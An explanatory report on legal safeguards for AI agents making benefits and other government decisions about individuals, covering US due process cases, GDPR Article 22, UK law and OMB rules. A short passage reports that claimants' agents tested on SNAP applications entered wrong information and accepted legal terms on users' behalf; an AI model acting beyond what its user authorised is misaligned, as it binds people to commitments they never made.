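# Safeguards for AI agents that make decisions about individuals in government

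## What AI agents decide about people in government

Government agencies decide who receives unemployment benefits or food assistance, who is investigated for fraud and who gets a security clearance. Officials have used software in this work for decades, and some agencies are now adding AI agents. These systems use an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, such as fetching records, asking questions and drafting or issuing a decision. Safeguards for these agents are the legal rules and working practices that let people learn why an agency made a decision about them, challenge it and get mistakes corrected.

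Much of the evidence comes from the United States, especially from unemployment insurance and the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps). Unemployment insurance pays people who lose a job through no fault of their own, and SNAP helps low-income households buy food. The federal government sets the broad rules for both programs, and state agencies take applications and decide cases. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin et al., 2025) reports that in 2020 roughly one in eight American adults drew unemployment benefits and one in eight Americans received SNAP.

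### One claim, from application to appeal

Suppose a warehouse worker quits to attend a training course and files for unemployment insurance. At intake, the worker tells the state agency how and why the job ended. The agency notifies the employer, who may dispute the account, for instance by replying that the worker left without a reason. During fact-finding, which can take weeks, the adjudicator who decides the claim questions the worker, the employer or both. To qualify, the worker must have earned enough during a set period, and must have either lost the job through no fault of their own or left it for a reason that state law accepts, such as some kinds of training. The agency then sends notice of its decision and the reasons for it. The worker or the employer can appeal, and an administrative law judge, who hears disputes over agency decisions, then holds a hearing. If nothing goes wrong,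 the first check arrives two to three weeks after filing.

A SNAP case works in a similar way, with a compulsory interview at the start. The household must also prove its income again at intervals that range from six months to two years or more.

AI tools have reached most of these steps. New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini model on how applicants submit information when they start an unemployment claim, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Indiana runs a generative chatbot that answers questions about a claimant's own eligibility. When Ho and colleagues tested it with earnings of $7,000, including $3,000 in one quarter, the chatbot wrongly replied that the claimant met the first two earnings requirements. Nevada uses generative AI in the fact-finding and decision steps to gather the data on a claim and recommend an outcome to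 an official. It has also worked with Google on a tool for appeals that analyzes the hearing transcript and documents and recommends a ruling. The state reports that this cuts the work from several hours to five minutes, and that a human referee reviews every case. Notice has the fewest examples so far, although *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that AI could explain adverse decisions (those that deny, cut, stop or reclaim something, or mark a person as a risk) far more clearly than agencies do now.

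Claimants may use agents too. Propel, which makes an app for benefit recipients, tried leading agent products on SNAP applications. *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?* reports that the agents found the right website, started the application, uploaded documents and spotted discrepancies, but also entered wrong information and accepted legal terms on the user's behalf. An agency may therefore receive errors from an applicant's agent before its own agent has acted. AI help with paperwork also adds to government caseloads. Some German social courts largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in cases in 2025. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) includes this rise among the 84 possible surges it collects.

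### How an agent differs from rule software and scores

An automated eligibility system is any software, with or without AI, that determines whether a person qualifies for a benefit or how much they get. Many follow fixed rules, such as a bot Connecticut introduced in 2021 that sorts SNAP renewals by whether the household's details have changed. If the bot finds nothing to review, staff need not verify its work. Somebody can read the bot's rules, even if they are bad, and predict what it will do with a given form.

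A statistical score is based on past cases. During the pandemic, Wisconsin and Google trained a model on four million unemployment claims that officials had already decided. For each new claim on hold, the model produced a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the claim was to deserve approval. Such a score can be hard to explain, but the model computes it only from the data it receives.

An agent does much more with the warehouse worker's claim. It reads the free text of the resignation letter and chooses whether to ask the employer for the departure date or rely on the college's enrollment record. It may conclude that a "certificate program" counts as approved training, or treat the employer's silence as agreement. Any of these small judgments can settle the claim, and the final letter may mention none of them. An agent can also decide without a necessary fact, a fault that *Learning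 When Not to Decide* (2026) calls "factual presumptuousness."

The agent's behavior can also change without any change in the law. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the agent may interpret the same resignation letter differently. To reconstruct what happened, the agency therefore needs to know not only the final outcome but also which sources the agent consulted, what it asked and did not ask, and which version of the model was running.

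Real products combine these designs, and agencies often don't describe clearly how. For the person, it matters which parts of the case were left to the software to decide.

### Qualifying for something and being trusted

The worker's claim calls for an eligibility decision, in which somebody applies conditions set by law to the facts. A trustworthiness decision is a judgment about whether a person is a risk. Fraud flags, security clearances and watchlists are examples, and they rest on a prediction of conduct or an assessment of character. The type of decision affects what the person can say in reply. Someone can use pay stubs to answer a finding that they earned too little, but it is much harder to know what would answer a finding that their file resembles those of people who committed fraud.

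Agencies easily slide from looking for payment errors to looking for fraud. In March 2026 David Knezek, chief operating officer of Michigan's health department, described a new AI tool for reading SNAP cases to state senators as a way to catch payment errors before money goes out. He then said it could target the cases "most likely for fraud," according to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Most payment errors are honest mistakes. Michigan has particular reason to keep the two apart, because its earlier unemployment system, MiDAS, treated data discrepancies as fraud. The state auditor reviewed 22,000 of the resulting fraud cases and found no fraud in 93% of them.

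### Three duties

Contestability is a person's practical ability to learn of a decision, understand it, challenge it and have it changed. The ability has to be practical because a right of appeal does little for someone who has no computer and ten days to respond. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that the US Constitution requires contestability for a wide range of government decisions. The requirement follows from procedural due process, the rule that government must give fair notice and a hearing before or after it takes away liberty or property.

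The duty of explanation requires a statement of reasons, which gives the person the facts, rule and evidence behind the decision. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) argues that people cannot meaningfully contest a decision that nobody can explain. Agencies have bought systems whose decisions they could not explain. Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who sued the state and won, told Axios that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked.

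The error-correction duty requires agencies to find and undo wrong decisions, including decisions about people who never appealed. A software fault repeats in every similar case, and an appeal corrects only one of them. Ho and colleagues therefore argue that agencies must evaluate a benefits system themselves rather than rely on a handful of plaintiffs to show whether it works.

### What offices were using in 2026

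Michigan's case reader, MiCARA, combines AI with rule-based indicators to look for inconsistencies before staff approve a SNAP case. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake) reports that the tool carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and found $150,000 in potential payment errors. That is less than $9 per review. The state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly, so outsiders cannot tell how many households had to answer unnecessary questions. Officials say the eligibility specialist remains responsible for every decision. When asked whether applicants know about the AI, the department replied that it informs them of "data matching and review processes." In July the ACLU of Michigan (2026), a civil liberties group, filed a records request about what it called an "opaque" decision to adopt the tool.

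Nevada spent about $1 million on software that gives each potential SNAP error a risk score, so that workers can check the most likely errors first. The vendor, SAS, says it helped caseworkers find $130,000 a month in overpayments during the first two months, and the state says it has caused no wrongful denials or delays. West Virginia paid nearly $900,000 for the same product and expects it to be fully running by early 2027. Florida's legislature approved $4 million for machine learning to reduce SNAP errors. In August 2026, seven Democratic members of Congress from Florida objected that the technology was "relatively unproven."

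By these descriptions, the SNAP tools mostly flag and rank cases and are not agents that investigate and decide. Federal agencies describe a similar division of labor. In July 2026, Department of Veterans Affairs officials said that AI would not replace the people who process veterans' claims (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). Representative Nikki Budzinski replied that some employees see the technology produce incorrect information. A month later, the Labor Department was considering using AI to sort accommodation requests from its disabled employees and flag missing documents (Heckman, 2026, *Labor looks to AI to tackle accommodation requests from disabled employees*).

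The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In April 2026, its government announced that it would move half of its sectors and services to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making" within two years (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*). Government of Dubai's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026) followed in May. Both documents describe what the government intends to do, and neither identifies a person whose case an agent decided.

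Documented cases of an AI agent refusing somebody a benefit with no official involved are hard to find, but simpler software commonly makes decisions without an official. By May 2024, 48 US states could decide Medicaid applications in real time, and in 28 of them software made most of those decisions. *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Kansas now leaves "auto-adjudication" of unemployment claims to machines, but does not specify what kind of software the state uses or whether that software can deny a claim.

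Wisconsin offers the best-documented example of a machine-learning model acting alone. Its unemployment agency had a backlog of 770,000 claims. The model could either lift the hold on a claim, which granted benefits, or leave the claim for an official, so it never denied anyone. The backlog was cleared in a month, and the head of the unemployment division said that the model "made no mistakes." The state's auditors found weekly projected error rates between 5.5% and 26.8% over the six months of use, and no proper procedure for monitoring accuracy after the initial tests. The agency rejected the auditors' call for continued testing. It seems to have understood the call as a demand to retrain the model, which it thought necessary only after a change in law or policy, for example. That argument was weak even for a fixed model, since the mix of claims can shift, and it doesn't hold at all for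 an agent whose model a supplier can replace at any time.

Pressure to do without officials is growing. Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that staffing cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Rojas was talking about IT work and wanted agents to have minimal privileges, but benefits offices are also short of staff.

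### The errors people already make

States are buying these tools largely because of their SNAP payment error rates, the percentage of benefit money paid above or below what households should have received. USDA (2026), the federal department that oversees SNAP, put the national rate at 10.62% for fiscal 2025, or $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments combined. The federal government used to pay the full cost of benefits, but under the 2025 tax and spending law (H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act), states with a rate of 6% or more must pay 5, 10 or 15% of that cost, in most cases as soon as October 2027. Nine states had rates low enough in 2025 to avoid paying, according to *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (Lieb, 2026). The same law raises the states' share of administrative costs from 50% to 75%, so they have to reduce errors with less money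 for staff.

The 2025 figure is a reasonable human baseline because, as the American Public Human Services Association (APHSA, 2026) notes, it mostly reflects how states worked before the new law. But it covers only households that received benefits, so it leaves out families that qualified and got nothing.

A separate measure, the case and procedural error rate, covers those families. It is the share of decisions to deny, end or suspend benefits that have at least one fault in the outcome, procedure, notice or timing. The rate rose from 23% in fiscal 2016 to 44.5% in fiscal 2023, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. The decision itself was wrong in 17% of cases, so the rate does not mean that nearly half of the households deserved benefits. In 18% the notice was inaccurate, in 15% it was unclear or not specific enough, and in 7% the agency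 sent none at all; one case can have several faults. For fiscal 2024, USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) gives a national rate of 43.81%, with South Dakota at 7% and Georgia at 82%.

Every quarter, the Labor Department audits 60 to 100 of each state's unemployment insurance determinations for fact-finding, application of the law and written reasoning. It counts a state's work as acceptable if 75% of them pass. Ho and colleagues calculate that states met this standard 52% of the time between 2010 and 2019.

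An agent therefore does not have to be perfect to improve on current practice. A clear, correct notice sent on time would already be progress. But states have more financial reason to reduce payment errors, which cost them money, than errors in denials, because the federal government does not penalize persistently high error rates in denials. A state can lower its payment error rate by turning away households whose income is hard to verify, and the eligible households it turns away are not counted in that rate. The ACLU of Michigan raised this objection in Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026), pointing to "incentives to deny the benefits in error." In fiscal 2024, the error rate for denials, terminations and suspensions was 30% in Nevada, 41% in West Virginia, 50% in Michigan and 55% in Florida. All four states have since put money or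 staff time into AI that looks for payment errors.

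## Working out what process the person is owed

When a state wrongly cuts off a household's benefits, the household can respond only through the procedures the law provides. Under the US Constitution, a court first considers whether the person has an interest that due process protects, then whether a hearing must come before the loss, and then what the hearing must include. Under European data protection law, the process a person is owed depends largely on how far the decision was automated.

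### Who has a protected interest

Procedural due process applies when government takes away liberty or property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents sued over the way the city stopped their welfare payments. The US Supreme Court held that such benefits are "a matter of statutory entitlement for persons qualified to receive them." It rejected the argument, which officials had long used, that welfare was neither liberty nor property because it was a privilege the state could withdraw. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, thought it strained belief to call a promise of charity the property of someone the government considered ineligible.

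An entitlement exists when the law obliges an agency to pay everyone who meets certain conditions. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a case about a college teacher whose one-year contract was not renewed, the Supreme Court explained that a person needs a legitimate claim to a benefit, not just a hope of getting it. Nobody has such a claim if officials may grant or refuse the benefit as they see fit. A person who asks for a discretionary hardship grant therefore often has no constitutional right to a hearing, and applicants for security clearances face a similar difficulty. One AI agent may process both SNAP renewals and hardship grants, so the agency has to determine whether an entitlement exists for each type of decision it hands over.

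The law is less settled for first-time applicants. The warehouse worker has claimed something that the law promises to everyone who qualifies, but nobody has yet found that the worker qualifies. The Supreme Court has not decided whether such applicants have a protected interest, but some federal appeals courts have held that they do when officials must approve everyone who qualifies. In *Cushman v. Shinseki* (2009), for example, one of these courts ruled for a veteran because the Department of Veterans Affairs had considered an altered medical record when it rejected his disability claim.

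Even applicants with a protected interest have a weaker case than recipients for a hearing before the decision. A recipient may already have committed next month's payment to rent, and the agency can keep paying while it hears the dispute, whereas an applicant has no payments to continue. This reasoning depends more on reliance than on need, since an applicant can need the money just as much as a recipient.

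Legislation provides much of the protection that the Constitution may not. As Lawfare notes, the federal laws behind many programs contain their own notice and hearing rules. The Social Security Act, for instance, requires states to offer a fair hearing to everyone whose unemployment claim they deny. The warehouse worker can therefore appeal whether or not a court would treat the benefits as property.

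The difference in protection may still affect where agencies make mistakes. Black predicted that *Goldberg* would hurt the poor, because an agency that cannot easily stop payments will investigate longer before it starts them. An agency today could respond similarly by having officials check every proposed termination while an AI agent refuses new applications with little supervision.

### Why welfare continues until a hearing

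New York City gave welfare recipients seven days' notice, through a letter and a meeting with a caseworker, before stopping their payments. Recipients could not appear before the official who made the final decision, and they could get a full hearing only after payments had stopped. In *Goldberg*, the US Supreme Court ruled that the hearing came too late. Stopping aid could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits," and the search for food and shelter would leave that person less able to fight the decision.

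The officials replied that earlier hearings would cost money and that the state would rarely recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime. The Court accepted that both costs were real, but thought the state could reduce them by holding hearings promptly and using its staff well. In its view, they did not outweigh the harm to someone wrongly cut off.

The hearing did not have to resemble a trial, but the Court required:

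- timely notice that details the reasons for stopping the benefit
- a chance to question adverse witnesses and to present arguments and evidence orally
- a lawyer, if the recipient wants to hire one
- an impartial decision-maker
- a decision that rests only on the legal rules and the evidence at the hearing
- a statement of reasons that identifies the evidence behind the decision.

A state that keeps paying benefits until its full hearing does not have to hold an earlier one. The US Supreme Court also accepted seven days' notice as generally sufficient, although it recognized that fairness might sometimes require longer.

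Some of the Court's reasoning applies readily to agents. The Court would not let a caseworker present the recipient's side, because the caseworker had usually gathered the facts behind the case for stopping aid. The same problem arises when an agent collects the evidence and then summarizes the recipient's reply for an official. The Court also said the person who decides after the hearing should not have taken part in the original determination. By analogy, the agent that proposed the termination should not draft the ruling on it. And if an agent searches another database after the hearing, the recipient must have a chance to respond to the results before an official relies on them.

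### Why disability benefits can stop first

Six years later, the US Supreme Court reached a different result for Social Security disability insurance in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and a back condition. In 1972 he completed a questionnaire about his health, and the state agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. The agency then wrote to him that it had tentatively found him able to work, and gave its reasons. Eldridge replied in writing that he had arthritis of the spine and that the agency already had enough evidence of his disability. His benefits ended that summer. He could have a hearing only afterward, and decisions from such hearings typically came more than a year after payments stopped.

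The Court held that this was enough. Welfare goes only to people with almost nothing, whereas disability insurance takes no account of savings or a spouse's earnings. A family that fell below subsistence could also apply for food stamps or welfare. The Court conceded that one can overstate this difference, since a person too disabled to work can hardly take a temporary job while waiting. Justice William Brennan, who had written *Goldberg*, noted in dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the parents and children were sleeping in one bed.

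The evidence differed too. Welfare disputes often depended on whether an official believed the recipient, and many recipients could not argue their case well in writing. Disability decisions usually relied on doctors' written reports, which officials could read without hearing anyone speak. But because Eldridge would receive full back pay if he won, the Court regarded his injury as similar in nature to a welfare recipient's, since both stood to lose income while they waited.

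The procedures the Court approved in *Mathews* required the agency to explain its reasons before stopping payments. The agency had sent Eldridge its tentative finding, and recipients were given a summary of the evidence, access to the file and time to reply. An AI agent that cuts off a disability payment overnight, with no warning, provides less process than the Court approved.

SNAP resembles the welfare benefits in *Goldberg* because households must be poor to receive it. Unemployment insurance is harder to classify because a claimant need not be poor, but a dispute about why someone left a job may depend on whether the official believes the worker or the employer. An exchange of documents may be adequate when an agent compares wage records, but it is much less adequate when the agent has in effect decided that the worker or the employer is lying.

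### Weighing the cost of an extra check

To decide what due process requires, courts now weigh the three factors that the US Supreme Court set out in *Mathews*:

- the private interest that the government's action affects
- the risk of a wrongful loss under existing procedures, and the probable value of additional safeguards
- the government's interest, including the money and staff time that those safeguards would require.

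An invented example shows how the factors interact. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 benefit renewals and wrongly stops payments in 300 of them (3%). The agency could have an official review every case before the agent's decision takes effect, at $25 a case. If the official catches 60% of the errors, the agency spends $250,000 to prevent 180 wrongful stops, or about $1,390 each. The other 120 households still wrongly lose their benefits.

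In general, the cost of averting one wrongful stop is *c* / (*p* × *q*), where *c* is the cost of reviewing a case, *p* is the share of cases the agent wrongly stops and *q* is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. Here that is $25 / (0.03 × 0.6), or about $1,390. If the reviewer catches only 30% of the errors, the cost doubles to about $2,780, so a hurried review can be poor value even if it costs less per case.

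The choice of cases to review matters even more. Suppose the agent proposes to stop payments in 1,000 of the 10,000 cases, including the 300 it gets wrong. If officials review only those 1,000, the agency spends $25,000 and averts the same 180 errors for about $139 each. The agent's error rate is 3% across all renewals but 30% among the terminations it proposes. The parties in *Mathews* disagreed in a similar way about how often the agency's decisions failed, with figures ranging from an overall reversal rate of 3.3% to a rate of 58.6% for reconsideration decisions that people appealed. The Court gave these rates limited weight, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not necessarily mean that the first decision was wrong on the evidence available at the time.

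Weighing costs is only part of the court's test. A household in the example might lose $250 a month for four months, then win its appeal and receive $1,000 in back pay. The agency's books would show no loss, even though the household went without the money for months. The Court in *Mathews* did not put a dollar value on such harm. It wrote that "financial cost alone is not a controlling weight," and it described notice of the case and a chance to answer it as the essence of due process. The balance of costs can affect when and how a hearing is held, but it cannot justify denying a person any chance to respond before the loss becomes final.

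Judges also give substantial weight to officials' good-faith view that their procedures are fair. That deference is hard to justify when an agency has never measured its AI agent's errors. Ho and colleagues go further and treat evaluation as a due process requirement in itself.

Critics of *Mathews* argue that the test undervalues dignity. Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, raised this objection in the year of the ruling. Under the test, an extra hearing is valuable to the extent that it prevents mistakes, so a hearing that doesn't change the result looks like a waste of money. But people may have good reason to want an official to listen to them even if they lose. In *Goldberg*, the Court had linked hearings to the nation's commitment to "the dignity and well-being of all persons."

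This objection becomes more pressing as agents become more accurate. If the agent in the example wrongly stopped one case in 1,000, reviewing every case would cost about $41,700 for each error prevented. An agency could use those figures to argue for removing the official altogether, which would leave everyone who lost a benefit, rightly or wrongly, with only software to deal with.

Critics who appeal to dignity give judges no way to decide how much procedure is enough, and Black had already complained in *Goldberg* that judges were writing their own views of fairness into the Constitution. The Court in *Mathews* also warned that money spent on hearings may come "out of the pockets of the deserving." Dignity is therefore a stronger argument for inexpensive safeguards, such as a clear explanation and a conversation with an official who can change the result, than for a full hearing over every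 disputed pay stub.

### What Article 22 of the GDPR forbids

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency in the case. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

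The prohibition has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on the person's explicit consent, or authorized by EU or national law. A benefits office will usually need the last exception, and the authorizing law must itself include safeguards for the person. According to the Court, these must include at least the right to have a human intervene, to express one's point of view and to challenge the decision. They must also include measures to reduce errors and correct inaccurate data. Stricter limits apply to sensitive information such as health data, which matters for any agent that handles disability claims.

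People also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. The preamble to the GDPR says that safeguards should include an explanation of the particular decision, although Article 22 does not list this safeguard.

This protection does not depend on whether the person already receives a benefit, so Article 22 would apply if software alone refused the warehouse worker's first claim in an EU country. It adds nothing when an official personally makes a bad decision, whereas US due process applies to a wrongful termination of benefits whether a person or a machine made the decision.

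### When a recommendation becomes the decision

Most of the agents and tools that states describe only recommend or flag, and an official decides. If that were enough to avoid Article 22, the rule would rarely affect government. The credit agency SCHUFA made a similar argument about its scores when it told a woman, known in the case as OQ, that its customers made the actual decisions. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, and she had asked the agency to give her her data and erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets.

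The CJEU disagreed, holding that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases." The judges also saw that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in protection. OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, which would not have made a decision, and the bank could not have explained a calculation it had never seen. The Court left the German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

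Nevada has a tool that recommends outcomes on unemployment claims. If a German office used a similar agent and its officials accepted 98 of every 100 recommended refusals, this would look much like the banks' treatment of a low score, and calling the output a recommendation would not help the office. But the Court set no percentage, and careful officials will often agree with an accurate agent. The office would therefore also need evidence of what its officials did with each case, such as whether they opened the documents or contacted the applicant.

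The law firm Bristows' *Who is making the automated decisions* points out that, under the ruling, a score may still fall outside Article 22 if the organization receiving it relies heavily on other factors. Part of the Court's reasoning was also that neither SCHUFA nor the banks, as separate companies, could give OQ a full explanation. That reasoning has less force for an office that runs its own agent, because the office can obtain all the information. But the Court's broad reading of "decision" does not depend on how many organizations are involved. It probably extends to an internal recommendation that officials almost always follow, although the judgment does not settle the point.

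Unlike the credit score, an agent can also influence a decision by selecting the documents that the official reads. An official might reject one recommendation in five but read only what the agent selected. In the warehouse worker's case, the agent never requested the college's enrollment record, and the official does not know it exists. The official has exercised real judgment, but the record's absence may have decided the claim. A court that looked only at how often officials disagree with the agent would miss this influence.

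The text of Article 22 may change. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus is a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that the Commission proposed to move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, but that a first compromise draft among member states dropped this change. In April 2026 the Council of the European Union, where national governments negotiate EU laws, was still discussing a second draft.

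### The UK's new approach

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied in full since February 5, 2026 and are not retroactive. An organization may now generally make a significant decision by software alone if it provides the required safeguards. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards."

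The organization must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards closely resemble the European ones. The main protection the public loses is the requirement that an agency fit every fully automated decision into a narrow exception before it begins.

A stricter rule still applies to sensitive data, including health information. Software alone may use such data to make a significant decision only if the person has given explicit consent, or if there are reasons of substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorized by law. An agent that assesses disability claims will often come under this rule, but one that checks only wages might not.

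For an agent that recommends, the central question in the UK is whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The Act requires anyone answering it to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person), but does not otherwise define "meaningful". With Parliament's approval, a minister may make regulations declaring that particular arrangements do or do not count as meaningful involvement. Ministers could therefore extend the safeguards to more agents or exempt arrangements in which the official does very little.

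The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has been trying to make the test more precise. It consulted on draft guidance from March 31 to May 29 (ICO, 2026), and its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions will follow. The draft gives "decision" a broad meaning, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Automated decision-making*. That makes it harder for an agency to claim that its agent only did preparatory work.

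There is evidence that organizations misdescribe what their software does. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that many employers said their recruitment tools merely supported decisions, but the ICO's evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organizations apply the idea of meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The recruitment findings don't show how often benefits offices make the same mistake, but they are a good reason to check an agency's description of its agent before accepting it.

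The Act has weaker rules for security work. Police and other law enforcement bodies may withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as national security, provided that a human meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision therefore falls outside that definition if an officer could have intervened, even if the officer never looked at the case.

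## Applying the special rules for government AI

Governments have also written rules for the AI their own agencies use. An agency first classifies what it wants the AI to do, and the classification determines how much testing, documentation and review the agency must carry out.

### How a US federal agency classifies a use

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, replaced the Biden administration's AI rules with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum known as M-25-21. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect such things as a person's rights, safety or access to government services. Because the wording is "a" rather than "the" principal basis, AI can qualify even if an official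 also relied on other evidence.

OMB presumes that AI is high-impact in certain kinds of work, including:

- deciding who gets or keeps federal benefits, detecting fraud and imposing penalties
- assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals who want to enter or stay in the country
- hiring, paying, disciplining and accommodating federal employees
- producing risk assessments of individuals for law enforcement.

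The AI that the Labor Department was considering for disabled employees' accommodation requests would fall under the employment category. An agency can overcome the presumption if an official explains in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use does not meet the definition.

The presumption is weakened by a limit on the list, which covers only AI "that serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action." An agency can admit that its tool looks for benefit fraud and still argue that an official makes the decision. OMB says a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but it adds in a footnote that AI can be part of a decision process in the listed categories without its output being a principal basis.

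The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, has tried to explain the difference. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) tells agencies to identify what actually justifies a decision. Suppose an AI tool summarizes a job applicant's documents and links each point to its source. If the official reads the documents and reaches an independent conclusion, OPM would generally not consider the tool high-impact. If the official just approves the tool's output, or gives written reasons for rejecting someone that only repeat the tool's, the hiring agency should treat the tool as high-impact. OPM wrote this guidance for hiring and does not speak officially for OMB, but the same reasoning could apply to benefits.

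Like the CJEU in the SCHUFA case, OPM looks at what officials actually do. Its test can also miss the influence of an agent that chooses which documents the official sees. This matters more for benefits than for hiring, because job applicants usually supply their own files, while an AI agent may assemble the file for a benefits decision.

The agency must also keep checking that officials review cases independently, but a finding that the use is not high-impact removes OMB's requirement to monitor it. OPM partly fills this gap by making accuracy checks on samples of cases a condition for some screening tools. Its model wording also commits an agency to revisit the finding if audits show that officials' review is not working.

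The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it does not govern the tools that Michigan and Nevada chose for their benefits offices. It also "does not create rights or obligations for the public." If an untested agent helped reject a veteran's claim, the veteran would have to rely on due process or the laws governing the program.

### What the high-impact label requires

An agency that uses high-impact AI must follow seven minimum practices:

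- test the AI before deployment
- complete an impact assessment
- monitor performance and harmful effects
- train the staff who use it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- offer people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate"
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

The impact assessment must compare the expected benefits with the agency's existing process and examine the data, the costs and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. These steps create a record that an auditor can check, although the reviewer works for the agency that wants to use the tool.

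Several of the requirements suit agents well. An agency that cannot inspect a supplier's model must still test it, for example by submitting cases and checking the answers. Monitoring must be able to detect changes to the AI after deployment, and the agency must explain in its impact assessment how it will reassess the system after a significant modification. If a supplier replaces the underlying model, the agency may therefore need to run new tests.

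The seven practices do not require the agency to tell people that it used AI. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Biden administration's rules did include notice and a chance to opt out. Without notice, the right to an appeal is less useful, because someone who doesn't know that an agent summarized their medical file has no reason to ask what the summary left out.

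OMB also allows three exits from some or all of these duties.

| Exit | When an agency can use it | What the agency must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | The project is limited in scale and duration, and the chief AI officer certifies it | Let people choose whether to take part where possible, and follow the seven practices where practicable |
| Waiver | A practice would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations | Recertify the waiver every year, report it to OMB and publish a summary |
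| Finding that the use is not high-impact | The AI's output does not meet the definition | Document the finding for the chief AI officer and publish a summary with the justification |

An agency that does not follow the seven practices must safely stop using the AI unless it has an exemption. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the practices.

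### Software that only follows human-written rules

OMB's definition of AI excludes "robotic process automation" and other systems that follow only rules people wrote. Such software has caused some of the worst failures in public benefits. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, used simple income averaging to claim debts that many welfare recipients did not owe. A US federal agency could build a system that does the same calculation today without having to follow any of the seven practices.

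It is less clear whether OMB's definition of AI covers Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS. Martin and colleagues call it "AI-driven," but software can treat a mismatch between two records as fraud by applying a fixed rule, without AI. The people accused would have suffered the same harm whether or not the system used AI.

There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. Fixed rules are predictable, and an agency that had to assess every spreadsheet would have little time for riskier systems. But readable rules protect people only if someone checks them. It would be better to exclude software that has little effect on people, whatever technique it uses.

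The exclusion also fits agents poorly because they often work alongside ordinary software. An agent might read a household's pay stubs and send an income figure to a calculator that applies fixed rules. The memorandum covers the parts of a system that implement AI or rely on it, so an agency might test the agent without the calculator. If the agent correctly reports a weekly wage and the calculator treats it as monthly, each part may pass its own test while the household gets the wrong benefit. The agency should test the whole process, from the documents it receives to the letter it sends.

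### What agencies did by the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put the seven practices in place or stop using the AI. FedScoop contacted 28 of them for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. The 90 include medical tools, such as AI that helps review colonoscopies, so readers can infer little about veterans' benefit claims from the total. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

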